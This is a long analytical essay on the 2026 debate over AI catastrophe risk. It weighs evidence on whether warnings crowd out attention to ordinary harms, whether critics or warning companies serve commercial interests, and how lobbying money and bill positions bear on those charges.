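Campaigns nevertheless behaved as if AI could win votes. Technology and AI ranked sixth among subjects by Democratic advertising spending, just ahead of crime. One advertisement in Montana showed the safety researcher Paul Christiano warning of extinction. The party's House campaign committee concentrated more on data centres, and attacked Republicans for backing tax breaks for the companies that build them. Hashim and colleagues think AI mattered mainly because it added to existing worries about corruption, jobs and electricity bills. Those worries seem to have remained politicians' main reasons for mentioning AI, even after the alarm of September.

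Campaigners focused on catastrophic risks and those focused on ordinary harms could both lose out if AI becomes a partisan issue. In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) report a survey experiment with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy, and conclude that AI mobilises people less when it is politicised.

### News coverage

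If catastrophe dominated news about AI, it should account for a large share of the articles about AI's dangers. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, studied 16,312 English-language news articles from 27 countries that described negative effects of AI. The articles were published between January 2022 and October 2024, which includes the dates of both 2023 letters. The researchers used the language model GPT-4o to summarise the harms in each article and sort them into categories. An article could count in more than one category.

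| Kind of risk | Share of articles |
|---|---|
| Societal, such as job losses and political deception | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related, such as discrimination and loss of privacy | 32.9% |
| Cognitive, such as over-reliance on AI | 14.2% |
| Unsafe content, such as abuse images or weapons instructions | 8.3% |
| Existential, including loss of control | 7.2% |
| Environmental | 1.9% |

Articles about societal risks outnumbered those about existential risk by seven to one. Allaham and colleagues compared GPT-4o's sorting with 1,060 harms they had sorted by hand, and found that it had put about 15% in a clearly wrong category. They kept only the categories in which it found at least 70% of the cases that belonged there. Even if it missed 30% of the articles about existential risk and wrongly included none, their true share would be only about 10%.

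Extensive news coverage of "discrimination" by AI doesn't guarantee much attention to the people whom AI ethics researchers want to protect, because the category can include very different complaints. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) compared American outlets by political leaning. Discrimination and toxic content appeared in 36% of the articles about AI's harms from the most right-wing outlets, and in 25% of those from the most left-wing ones. But the right-wing articles included complaints that chatbots are biased against conservatives and that Google's Gemini had drawn America's founding fathers as people of colour. The left-wing articles included reports of mortgage software that discriminated against applicants of colour, and of a pregnant woman whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition.

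These figures make it hard to argue that catastrophe dominated reporting on AI's dangers up to late 2024, but they don't show whether it displaced other coverage. An average over almost three years can hide a few weeks in which extinction filled the front pages, and an article on page 20 counts as much as one on page 1. The researchers could only collect articles that were free to read. Their data end almost two years before Coxon resigned, and coverage in the autumn of 2026 may have been very different.

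Shares of coverage can also mislead when the total changes. Suppose newspapers publish 100 articles a week about AI's dangers, 7 about extinction and 93 about ordinary harms. After a famous resignation, they publish 160 a week, 60 about extinction and 100 about ordinary harms. The share about ordinary harms has fallen from 93% to about 63%, even though the number of such articles has risen. A test of crowding out would have to check whether the weekly number of articles about ordinary harms fell.

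A study of news coverage would also need a category for articles that discuss both kinds of risk. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) notes that one earlier scheme includes such a "balanced" narrative. If a resignation over extinction risk leads a reporter to write about job losses in the same article, coverage of one risk is drawing attention to the other.

### Laws and money

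Crowding out is more plausible in institutions than in individuals. People can worry more about one risk without worrying less about another, but a legislative committee has limited time. If it has ten days for hearings on AI and spends eight on loss of control, it has two left for everything else. The experiments with headlines provide no evidence about crowding out in institutions, and the opinion polls provide very little.

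Most AI laws and proposals in American states still deal with ordinary harms, so they give limited support at best to the claim that talk of catastrophe crowds those harms out. Legislators might have passed more laws on ordinary harms without the warnings about catastrophe. The FRONTIER Act in Congress fits the claim better, because its sponsors dropped the original draft's requirement to disclose mass layoffs. But sponsors drop provisions for many reasons, including opposition from employers, so the omission alone doesn't show that concern about catastrophe was the cause.

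Some critics have changed their minds. When Hoes and Gilardi published their results, Arvind Narayanan said he had been wrong about the distraction argument. He doubted that talk of catastrophe distracts either individual opinion or the coalitions that influence policy. In his view, campaigners for AI safety and for AI ethics have often benefited from each other's work since President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, although they are generally unwilling to cooperate. His view is an informed judgement rather than a measurement, though he has no stake in defending talk of extinction.

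Counting laws by subject would be a useful start, but a count gives a one-page disclosure rule the same weight as the EU's AI Act. Grant figures are easier to add up but just as easy to misread. Suppose a foundation raises its yearly grants for preventing catastrophe from $10 million to $40 million, and its grants for work on discrimination and fraud from $10 million to $12 million. Spending on catastrophe may have crowded out the other work even though both budgets grew. If the foundation would otherwise have given $18 million to work on discrimination and fraud, that work has lost $6 million, or 20 cents for every extra dollar spent on catastrophe. If the extra money came instead from a malaria programme, or from a donor who would never have funded work on ordinary harms, that work has lost nothing.

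A convincing study would therefore have to estimate what institutions would have done without the warnings. Coxon's resignation offers one opportunity, because no legislature or foundation had planned for it. Researchers could count hearings, bills, enforcement actions and grants on each kind of harm before and after 8 September 2026. They could compare the changes with those in an unrelated field, such as food safety, to allow for the election and the normal legislative calendar. Most state legislatures do most of their work in the first half of the year, so the bills of 2027 should be more informative than anything from the autumn. The main difficulty would be separating the effect of the warnings from that of the attack on Hugging Face, which gave legislators separate reasons to change priorities.

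An experiment could avoid that difficulty. Researchers would randomly assign legislators' staff to read a briefing on AI catastrophe or on a subject unrelated to AI, then ask them to divide the next 100 hours of committee work among catastrophic risk, AI's ordinary harms and everything else. If the staff who read about catastrophe gave fewer hours to ordinary harms than the others did, the critics would have direct evidence of crowding out. If they instead took the hours from unrelated work, such as road maintenance, the warnings would not have reduced attention to harms such as biased software. The researchers would need to repeat the briefings over several months and check what the committees then did, since staff may plan their time differently on a questionnaire than in a real session.

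## The charge that critics serve commercial or libertarian interests

Many AI companies would benefit if people worried less about catastrophe, because this would spare them tests, licences and delays. Some people who fear a catastrophe conclude that critics advise less worry because the industry pays them or because they dislike government. The charge predates ChatGPT, and a researcher who examined it at length in 2018 found little evidence for it at the time.

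### Baum and the tobacco precedent

Seth Baum directs the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, which studies threats to civilisation. In a paper summarised in the institute's *Superintelligence Skepticism As A Political Tool* (2018), he distinguished two kinds of doubt about superintelligence. Intellectual scepticism is doubt meant to improve understanding of the subject, and politicised scepticism is doubt voiced in public for another purpose. A computer scientist might say that superintelligence is a century away because current methods look too weak, and a lobbyist might say the same thing to stop a bill. A listener can't tell the two apart by their words, and Baum pointed out that one person can have both aims.

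Baum's main precedent was tobacco. In December 1953 the heads of several US cigarette companies met because new research might lead the government to curb smoking. According to AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, they decided to ask for more evidence instead of attacking the findings directly. As long as the science looked unsettled, they could call regulation premature. Other companies later did the same with acid rain, global warming and toxic chemicals, often with help from people who opposed regulation on principle. This doesn't require lying, because some question about a risk is always open. The method also works for ordinary harms. AlgorithmWatch describes a lawsuit over addictive design in which experts from Meta and YouTube argued that the evidence was too weak to blame their products.

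In 2018 Baum found only hints that scepticism about AI risk served other interests. Some researchers seemed to dismiss grand predictions to protect their field, which had lost funding when earlier predictions failed. Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook and Eric Schmidt of Google's parent company played down the danger while their companies had reason to avoid regulation. Baum also named the psychologist Steven Pinker, whose scepticism fits a broader account of human progress, but knew of no evidence about Pinker's motives. But sceptics ran no advertising campaigns and rarely attacked people who were worried about AI. Of 45 projects to build artificial general intelligence, only two dismissed the risks.

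Baum took no side on how dangerous superintelligence is. He wrote that the sceptics might be right and that politicised scepticism could even do good if it stopped a harmful regulation. He also thought that companies might do the opposite and voice concern to look responsible.

The evidence that libertarianism lay behind the scepticism was weaker still. Baum cited a survey of 600 technology entrepreneurs, most of whom held the views of American liberals, except that they tended to oppose government regulation. Opposition to AI rules is a poor sign that someone is a libertarian, because an entrepreneur can oppose regulation and still favour higher taxes on the rich.

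Baum expected politicised scepticism to work well if companies tried it. The people who know most about AI are often those a regulator would restrict. Outside doctors could study what cigarettes did to smokers, but a government that wants to know what an unreleased model can do has to ask its developer or hire people who recently worked for a developer.

### From scepticism to denial

In *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, took the comparison further by adapting a definition of climate change denial. He defined AI risk denial as dismissal or unwarranted doubt that contradicts "the scientific consensus on AI risk". He recalled that tobacco companies had called cigarettes safe and that oil companies had rejected concerns about the climate "despite knowing better". He said AI developers' conflict of interest was "unquestionable".

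Yampolskiy is more careful elsewhere in the paper. He reserves the word "denial" mainly for people who reject even the risks of existing systems. He accepts the word "scepticism" for doubts about superintelligence, because the evidence is weaker and nobody can test a system that doesn't exist. He also calls the sceptics "very smart, ethical human beings".

The comparison fails mainly because AI has no equivalent of the consensus on climate change. Climate scientists can measure temperatures and gases, and their projections start from fairly simple physics. For this reason, Baum doubted that experts would ever agree as much about superintelligence. The consensus Yampolskiy describes exists mainly among AI safety researchers, many of whom chose the field because they already thought AI was dangerous. He calls AI researchers who don't work on safety the "wrong experts", which excludes most of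 the people who might disagree. One of his own examples of scepticism is a 2009 expert panel, convened by the president of the field's main scholarly society, that doubted people would lose control of intelligent systems on a large scale. Later surveys show that many AI researchers take extinction seriously, but their estimates differ too much to form a consensus that sceptics could deny.

The label is also a poor fit for people who put present harms first. Yampolskiy lists a preference for short-term concerns among the sceptics' objections. But Gebru and her colleagues argue that existing systems do serious damage, which makes them the opposite of deniers by his definition.

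Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) begin *AI Risk Skepticism*, a later survey with almost the same title, by promising to "implicitly reveal the motivations of these critics". Further on, they concede that they can't in good faith say whether any sceptic has an ulterior motive. They are right to concede this, because an honest person and a paid one can make the same argument.

The word has since spread to other disagreements. Rutger Bregman's *An Inconvenient Truth About AI*, whose title recalls Al Gore's climate film, uses "deniers" for people who call the investment in data centres a bubble. But calling it a bubble is a claim about demand, and someone who expects AI companies to lose a great deal of money could still be afraid of what they build.

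### Johnston's study of the backlash

Tyler Johnston's September 2026 study tries to show in detail that people with a stake in AI now organise much of the scepticism. Johnston used keyword searches and AI tools to collect over 10,000 posts and identify dozens of accounts behind the attacks. One of the nine lines of attack was that effective altruism is a "doomer cult". Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and some of its donors fund AI safety work. Other posts tied AI safety to the "woke left", criticised METR, which evaluates AI models, or argued that existing liability law can take the place of regulation.

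Johnston found that much of the backlash came from an overlapping set of accounts with ties to the industry or the government. They included the accounts of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) and Leading the Future, a political group that the firm's founders fund. Others belonged to the White House, which reposted a Pentagon account's call for "Americanism, not effective altruism", and to the podcast that David Sacks co-hosts.

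These links are mostly public, and there is little reason to doubt them. But they don't show what share of critics have such ties, because Johnston chose the accounts for the views they were promoting. Suppose he had examined 60 accounts and found that 40, or two-thirds, had links to the industry. If 2,000 accounts had made the same arguments and the other 1,940 had no links, the true share would be 2%. A few linked accounts with large audiences could still have started much of what the others repeated, but showing that would require a study of who copied whom.

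Johnston himself names heavy posters with no known industry ties, such as Brian Roemmele and Mike Adams, and a few on the left, such as Jim Stewartson, who call safety fears industry hype. The nine lines also differ in kind. The claim that liability law is sufficient, for example, is a policy argument that people can make without wanting to smear anyone.

The study appeared in Model Republic, which publishes work by the Midas Project. Johnston is the executive director of the project, which Hashim (2026) calls an advocacy group in *Innovation Council’s directors include execs at David Sacks’ VC firm*. OpenAI has subpoenaed Johnston, which he discussed on a Future of Life Institute podcast. He therefore has an interest in the result, and that is a reason to check his method, as it would be if Leading the Future had published a study of its opponents. He also acknowledges that well-funded groups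 promote warnings about AI, and says any powerful interest group deserves scepticism.

Other cases offer more direct evidence of payment. The newsletter Obsolete reports that Build American AI, a nonprofit affiliated with Leading the Future, hired a marketing agency to pay social media influencers. An agency staff member said the goal was to shift public debate by presenting China's progress in AI as a threat to Americans. Johnston also found the nonprofit paying a contractor that used AI-generated "journalists" to attack the industry's critics. Leading the Future replied that it had not known about the platform and that an outside vendor seemed to have used it.

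Similar wording can also reveal coordination. Thousands of strangers may post on the same day after a famous resignation, but they rarely choose the same words. In *Right-wing pundits suddenly hate an AI bill* (2026), Johnston pointed out in January that more than a dozen conservative influencers were posting suspiciously similar attacks on a bill to keep advanced AI chips out of China. Johnston said only that the similarities hinted at coordination.

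### Anti-regulation money

In 2018 Baum could say that sceptics about superintelligence were not spending much on politics, but opponents of AI regulation now are. Leading the Future is a network of super PACs, American political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Fortune (2025) reported that it began in August 2025 with plans to spend $100 million supporting AI-friendly politicians in both parties. According to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, it wants light regulation and a single national set of AI rules that would override state laws.

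Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a page that tracks the network's finances, reports that its super PACs raised $80.8 million and spent $37.6 million across 50 races. Four people gave about 93% of the money raised. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, together gave another $25 million.

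Several larger totals measure something else:

- Leading the Future said in April 2026 that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Build American AI doesn't have to name its donors, so outsiders can't check most of the difference.
- Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counts over $180 million in gifts from AI companies, executives and investors. That includes money from Anthropic, which supports a rival network, Public First, that wants stronger safeguards.
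- The $79 million that AI super PACs spent on 68 congressional seats, reported by Stan, also covers both networks. Leading the Future's $37.6 million is a little under half of it, so the side that wants stricter rules apparently spent slightly more.

Innovation Council Action, a group that opposes AI regulation, promised to spend $100 million on the midterm elections, but Hashim reports that the money never appeared. Two of the group's three directors are executives at Craft Ventures, the investment firm that Sacks founded. The firm says it is not a donor to the group or involved in it, and that its employees may serve on nonprofit boards in a personal capacity.

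Leading the Future's largest single expense was $8.2 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's RAISE Act who was seeking the Democratic nomination for a seat in Congress. Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. In the general election, the network spent the most supporting a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found that by late October only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races.

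These sums show that a few rich people strongly want to prevent strict AI laws and will pay to do so. But the money went to advertisements about candidates, and it is not evidence that anyone paid Pinker or any other critic to doubt that AI could cause extinction.

### What a motive shows about the truth

A critic can take the industry's money, share its politics, or be wrong about the risk, and any one of these can be true without the others. The much higher rate of cancer among smokers showed that cigarette companies were wrong to deny that smoking causes it. If the companies had instead paid scientists to say that cigarettes cause cancer, the scientists would have been corrupt, but their claim would still have been true.

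A speaker's motive affects how much a listener should learn from their opinion. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 20% chance that the risk of an AI catastrophe is negligible, and an investor in AI companies then says that it is. The investor would say so 90% of the time if it were true and, because saying so is good for business, 80% of the time if it were false. In 100 such cases, the risk would be negligible in 20, and the investor would say so in 18 of them. It wouldn't be negligible in the other 80, but the investor would still say it was in 64. The statement would therefore be true in 18 of the 82 cases in which the investor made it, so the listener's estimate should rise only to about 22%.

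A disinterested expert might also call the risk negligible 90% of the time when it is, but only 30% of the time when it isn't. The same statement from this expert should raise the belief that the risk is negligible to 43%. The table adds two more speakers.

| Speaker | Calls the risk negligible when it is | Calls it negligible when it isn't | Listener's belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disinterested expert | 90% | 30% | 43% |
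| Investor with a strong motive | 90% | 80% | 22% |
| Spokesperson who always follows a script | 100% | 100% | 20% |
| Company that speaks up mainly when the danger is real | 50% | 90% | 12% |

A motive normally makes a statement less informative, so the belief stays close to 20%. A denial is evidence of danger only if the speaker is more likely to make it when the danger exists than when it doesn't, as in the last row. A company might behave this way if its own tests had found a serious problem and it expected regulators to hear of it. This is why internal documents matter so much in cases like tobacco. ExxonMobil's scientists confirmed the science of climate change while its publicity campaigns cast doubt on it, and that contradiction is much more damaging than its sale of oil.

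Coordination reduces the value of testimony further. If ten investors like the one in the example reached their opinions independently, hearing all ten would raise the belief from 20% to about 45%, roughly as much as hearing one disinterested expert. If one publicist wrote all ten statements, they would count as one and raise the belief only to 22%. This is the best reason to care about Johnston's study, because a reader who sees the same claim from fifty accounts may mistake it for fifty independent opinions.

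Arguments are different from testimony because a listener can check them. If a paid economist says that a rule would delay a treatment and cause deaths, the calculation is no better or worse than if a volunteer had made it. But many arguments contain a premise that only the speaker can confirm, such as a company's report that its own tests found nothing dangerous. The speaker's motive matters for that premise and for what the speaker leaves out, since a campaign can mislead people with true statements if it funds only the convenient ones.

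Opponents of regulation also argue from motive. Sacks has attributed fears about AI to "propaganda money", which, according to Fortune (2025), comes largely from effective altruists. A suspicious motive cannot refute a belief, because if it could, Sacks and Johnston would both have refuted their opponents, and the risk would be both negligible and serious.

### Four tests for capture

Outsiders can't observe motives, but they can look for signs that an interest has captured someone's judgement. Four questions help:

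- Did the person hold the view before having an interest in it?
- Has the person said things that damage that interest?
- Do experts with nothing to gain reach the same conclusion?
- Does the person lobby for the same things in private, and pay for the same things, as they support in public?

The answers help a listener estimate how likely somebody would be to call the risk negligible even if it weren't, which is how the investor and the disinterested expert differed. The answers don't settle whether the person is right. Alexander used the questions about earlier views and independent experts to defend AI company leaders who warn of catastrophe against the opposite charge.

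Critics of the catastrophe case differ too much to be judged as a group. In *The AI safety debate is confusing*, McQue (2026) describes many competing voices and ideologies, with both Sacks and Gebru among the main figures.

The charge applies most strongly to Andreessen. His firm was already investing in AI when he published *Why AI Will Save the World* in 2023, so the essay's optimism served an interest he already had. His confidence that people will control AI like any other technology also has little independent support, since many of the researchers in Grace's surveys saw a real chance of disaster. But his spending matches his public position. He gave $25 million to a network that openly opposes strict rules, and readers can allow for an open interest more easily than a hidden one.

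The network he funds is less consistent. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) describes an advertisement from the network's Democratic arm that praised a candidate in Utah because he "fought back against MAGA", President Trump's political movement. Another AI-funded advertisement called a Republican in Texas a "MAGA warrior", and voters could not tell from either phrase what the donors want.

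A more serious inconsistency may concern liability. One of Johnston's nine lines of attack is that liability law makes regulation unnecessary. Leading the Future, whose account helped spread the backlash, wants federal rules that would override stronger state rules on liability and other subjects, according to Citation Needed. Anyone who tells the public to rely on the courts while working to weaken the claims people can bring would fail the question about lobbying, unless the federal rules were just as strict.

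Sacks, like Andreessen, invests in technology companies. In the autumn of 2026 he opposed a slowdown that the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed, and warned of regulatory capture, the shaping of rules to serve the regulated industry. His position matches his commercial interest even though it sets him against the largest companies, because an investor who funds smaller firms could lose a great deal from rules that favour large ones.

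Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, is a harder case. Alexander points out that LeCun, who says he isn't worried, runs an AI company worth $3 billion. The company can't have caused his opinion, because he had dismissed fears of extinction for years before he founded it. But he was Meta's chief AI scientist for much of that time, so commercial interest can be fully ruled out as the cause only if he already held the opinion before he joined Meta in 2013.

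The question about earlier views is a poor test of ideological influence, because people usually acquire their politics long before they think about AI. Adam Thierer published *Permissionless Innovation* in 2014, years before ChatGPT, so money from the recent AI boom is unlikely to explain his opinion. But he would probably oppose licensing rules for almost any new technology, so his opposition is weak evidence about AI in particular. The same is true of support for AI rules from somebody who wants strict rules for every industry.

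Pinker's case is similar, since he believed in progress before the present argument began. In October 2026 Alexander challenged him to a public debate. Pinker declined but sent a list of reasons why AI might not be so dangerous. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (2026), Alexander called Pinker's public writing on the subject "dishonorable" but set out to answer his arguments. That was the right response even if Alexander's opinion of him was fair, because the strength of Pinker's reasons doesn't depend on his honour.

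Critics on the left are unlikely to be serving commercial interests. Gebru worked at Google when she co-wrote "Stochastic Parrots", and lost her job there in a dispute over the paper. The rules she and her co-authors later called for would cost AI companies money. Grossman thinks no AI problem involves "a digital demon that kills us all", but calls the problems widespread and multiplying. Grossman's article also lists the industry's victims, which someone protecting the industry would be unlikely to do.

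They may have a professional interest instead. A researcher who studies discrimination by software gains grants and readers if the public worries about discrimination, and loses them if it worries about extinction. This resembles the motive Baum suspected in AI academics who wanted to protect their field. Safety researchers have an equal professional interest, since their jobs depend on other people taking the danger of extinction seriously. Surveys of researchers outside the two fields are a better guide than either group's opinion.

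Newport is a counterexample to the idea that denying superintelligence is a way to avoid regulation. He calls superintelligence a fairy tale, but he wants the government to intervene because he thinks the companies' "ideological commitments to superintelligence" have made them reckless. The companies could hardly use him as an advocate for their interests.

*The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics* (Salvaggio, 2025) also does well on the questions about motive. Eryk Salvaggio, an artist and researcher, criticises the power of AI companies and wants safety analysis to cover how they design and use their products. He compares AI with the Chevrolet Corvair, a car whose dangerous design led to changes in how companies built cars. Unlike most people on either side, he also grants his opponents good faith, saying that the camp that fears superintelligence is "not full of cynics and frauds".

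But Salvaggio was wrong about the technology. In October 2025 he wrote that apparent improvements in AI were often "user experience design tricks", and that people were mistaking more plausible sentences for better reasoning. Three months earlier, AI systems had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where contestants have to write correct proofs. He could have made this mistake without a company paying him, and an investor who had predicted rapid progress in order to raise money would have been closer to the truth.

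## The charge that those who warn of catastrophe serve AI companies

The opposite charge is that AI companies gain when people fear their products. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI supported a slowdown while competing to build the most powerful AI, and many people concluded that the warnings must be good for business. They gave four different accounts of how:

- Warnings advertise the product, because software that could destroy humanity must be very capable.
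- Warnings distract people from harms the companies already cause.
- Warnings lead to rules that only large companies can afford, which shuts out rivals.
- The people who warn are sincere, but the rules they propose suit their own companies.

Someone can hold the last view without accusing anyone of lying, so evidence of sincerity can't refute it.

### Fear as advertising and as distraction

Karpf cites two writers who see the warnings as advertising. Ryan Broderick wrote that "the AI industry wants us to keep talking about AI like this", and the financial columnist Matt Levine often points out that Sam Altman's talk of ending the world is a very good sales pitch. Karpf himself treats the hype as a byproduct of sincere warnings.

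Warnings of catastrophe can attract investors, but AI companies have safer ways to impress them. By late 2026 they could advertise a proof of the Riemann hypothesis without making customers worry that the product might escape its maker's control.

In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, a December 2025 essay in the magazine Noema, O'Sullivan, a lecturer at University College Cork, argues that talk of superintelligence serves AI companies as both advertising and distraction. O'Sullivan says it justifies enormous valuations for companies that haven't shown they can cover their costs. The main accusation is that it turns questions about workers and biased software into puzzles about machine minds. O'Sullivan calls this sleight of hand "neither accidental nor benign". The essay's examples of neglected people include Amazon warehouse staff whose handheld devices time their movements, and moderators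 who watch videos of abuse so that AI systems can learn to filter them.

As evidence that governments have followed the companies' lead, O'Sullivan points to President Biden's 2023 executive order, which mentioned discrimination and labour but put its firmest duties on developers of very large models. That is a fair reading of the order, but the EU's AI Act and most American state laws deal mainly with ordinary harms. O'Sullivan also needs evidence of intent, such as a company memo, and cites none. People who fear catastrophe would welcome some of the essay's remedies, including making developers show that a system is safe before release and setting international limits on the most dangerous research.

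### Fear as a way to shut out rivals

*Give Us a Monopoly or Everyone Dies!* (Coulter, 2026) makes the argument about regulatory capture from the political right. Like Cochrane, Coulter thinks compliance costs protect large companies from newcomers. The economist George Stigler won a Nobel Prize partly for pointing out that established firms benefit from regulation. Coulter adds that companies always frighten the public first. Airlines warned for decades that open competition would make planes crash, but flying has become cheaper and safer since deregulation in 1978. Philip Morris, which had half the American cigarette market, lobbied for a law against the free samples and branded merchandise that a new brand would have needed to become known.

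Neither example supports Coulter's conclusion about AI. Amodei wants to copy the airline safety rules, which Congress kept in 1978 when it stopped controlling fares and routes. The tobacco law may well have helped Philip Morris, but cigarettes still kill people, so a company can profit from a rule against a real danger.

The argument about costs also depends on which companies a rule covers. A $10 million annual audit would cost 0.02% of revenue for a company with $50 billion in sales and 2% for one with $500 million. If the audit rule used the $500 million threshold in California's SB 53, startups below it would pay nothing, and the burden relative to revenue would be heaviest for a challenger that had just passed it.

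Requiring a licence to train large models would be a bigger threat to competition. So would banning the publication of model weights, because free models compete with the ones companies sell. Reason's *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026) argues that fear of superintelligence is already making AI less transparent and more concentrated in a few companies. Fear could have these effects even if nobody intended them.

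### Sincere warnings and self-serving rules

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, grants that Amodei's warnings are sincere, but doesn't say the same of Altman's or Musk's. He argues that Amodei's concern comes second to commercial ambition, since Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock offering. Karpf also says that all of Amodei's September proposals would benefit Anthropic. For example, one would have the government make rivals adopt tests that Anthropic already runs.

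Karpf's most detailed objection is to embedded evaluators, the outside experts who would work inside each company. Someone would have to pay them, and Karpf keeps seeing Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. If evaluators earn about as much, he expects the money to come from funders who are heavily invested in Anthropic. If they earn a fifth as much, $80,000, he expects them to eventually apply for jobs at the company they are checking, which would give them a reason not to cause trouble.

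Karpf expects that, without government enforcement, the evaluators will resemble Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's misleading accounts. Amodei gave METR as an example of an evaluator, but Karpf quotes the writer SE Gyges, who says that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could withdraw any authority METR has over it.

Bank supervision shows that the pay problem can be at least partly solved. The agency that supervises America's national banks is funded by fees that the banks must pay, and senior examiners have to wait a year before joining a bank they supervised. Congress could set up something similar for AI, and Amodei's November outline would at least make embedded evaluators compulsory.

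But Anthropic's draft federal bill, which Politico published in October, is much closer to what Karpf feared. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) says the bill would let companies pay their own evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the results. Hashim adds that the evaluators could certify themselves, and cites Charlie Bullock's warning that they would compete to offer the least bothersome audit. The condition on payment doesn't prevent this. If an evaluator charges $3 million a year and expects to keep a satisfied client for ten years, an honest warning in the first year wouldn't affect that year's fee, but the evaluator could lose the other $27 million.

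Karpf goes too far when he says that Amodei trusts the industry to regulate itself. Three months earlier, Amodei had proposed that the government be able to block dangerous models. Not every proposal would obviously help Anthropic, either, since a limit on the pace of progress hurts whoever is ahead the most. Karpf's own position also has a gap, because he wants the government to enforce the rules but thinks the Trump administration will never govern AI sensibly. He would therefore slow the industry for now by opposing data centres.

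Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, makes a similar criticism of strategy. Alexander (2026), in *Against SURA*, would prefer a global pause but argues that if none is possible, companies that take alignment seriously should stay ahead of those that don't, and spend their lead on safety research just before releasing superintelligence. Buterin replies in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) that this has the same effect as an openly nationalist race, because both encourage people who consider themselves the good guys to accelerate. His reply leaves out the time that Alexander's plan sets aside for safety research. But each company would decide for itself whether it was one of the careful ones and when to stop, with billions of dollars at stake.

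### Alexander's reply

Alexander responded in October 2026 to people who call the warnings a corporate plot. He argued that independent experts are just as worried, that company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that such a plot would be very bad business.

There is good evidence that independent experts also see a risk of catastrophe. The researchers in Grace's 2024 survey gave high estimates of the risk, and most of them were academics. Alexander adds the example of people who left the industry. Daniel Kokotajlo, who puts the chance of AI killing everyone at about 80%, refused to sign an agreement not to criticise OpenAI, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in equity.

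Alexander's "just as worried" claim is harder to establish, because he doesn't compare employees with outsiders who answered the same question. People who resign in protest are also a self-selected group. He describes Geoffrey Hinton as unaffiliated with a major AI company, though Hinton worked at Google until 2023. Still, company marketing is a poor explanation for why so many academics are afraid.

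The argument about earlier views is the strongest, at least for Amodei. Alexander links to a 62-page record of a conversation from October 2013 in which Amodei discussed the danger with Eliezer Yudkowsky and others. Amodei didn't work in technology then, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he said on a podcast that he feared an arms race and hoped AI organisations would cooperate. That year he also hired an adviser, Page Hedley, who suggested a coalition of laboratories that would eventually coordinate with an international body. Amodei's plan of September 2026 is quite similar, so the remedy he proposes also predates Anthropic. Musk called AI potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons in 2014, the year before he helped to found OpenAI.

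This shows that commercial interest didn't create the belief, but a company can still profit from something its founder has believed for years.

The claim that a plot would be bad business is the weakest of the three. It has some support, because companies don't usually advertise their products by asking the government to take the power to block them, and Amodei says Anthropic's support for regulation is part of the reason some government departments have treated it with hostility. But investors weren't put off. *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic's stock offering on 19 November, ten weeks after Coxon resigned, was the largest ever, raising more than $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Nobody can say whether the company would have been worth more or less without the warnings.

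Alexander's reply therefore answers the claim that companies invented the danger to sell their products. It is less effective against the charges of distraction and capture, because a company could exploit a fear that its leaders and independent experts really share. It doesn't answer Karpf, who accepts that Amodei is sincere but objects to what he proposes.

### What Coxon gave up

Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said in Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*. He still has equity in OpenAI, so he could profit if his warning made AI companies look more valuable, but he would probably lose money if governments slowed them down. Karpf expected him to find another well-paid job in AI safety within a week, which would reduce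 his sacrifice but not eliminate it.

Coxon's resignation is good evidence that he meant what he said, but it is not evidence about the motives of the executives he left behind. He did complain, however, that they soften their fears in public, whereas a company that used fear as advertising would be more likely to exaggerate them.

### Which bills the companies supported

A company's position on particular bills is a better guide to its aims than its essays. Amodei defended Anthropic's record in a long post on X in early December 2026, and the Chinese news site 凤凰网 published a full translation in *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车”？* (2026). Much of the lobbying he describes happened in private, so outsiders can't check all of it. Two news reports cover the state bills, *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* (Zimmermann, 2026) on Illinois and The Information's *Anthropic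 Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* on a Massachusetts proposal that would make large developers hire independent evaluators every four months.

| Bill | Anthropic | Others |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (2024) | Sought amendments, then gave cautious support | Safety advocates were enthusiastic, and the large AI companies strongly opposed it |
| California SB 53 (2025) | Supported it, after drafting a stronger version | The bill's author compromised so that another large company would at least stay neutral |
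| Illinois audit law (2026) | Endorsed it | OpenAI also endorsed it |
| Massachusetts evaluation bill | Supported it | Google and OpenAI disagreed with Anthropic |
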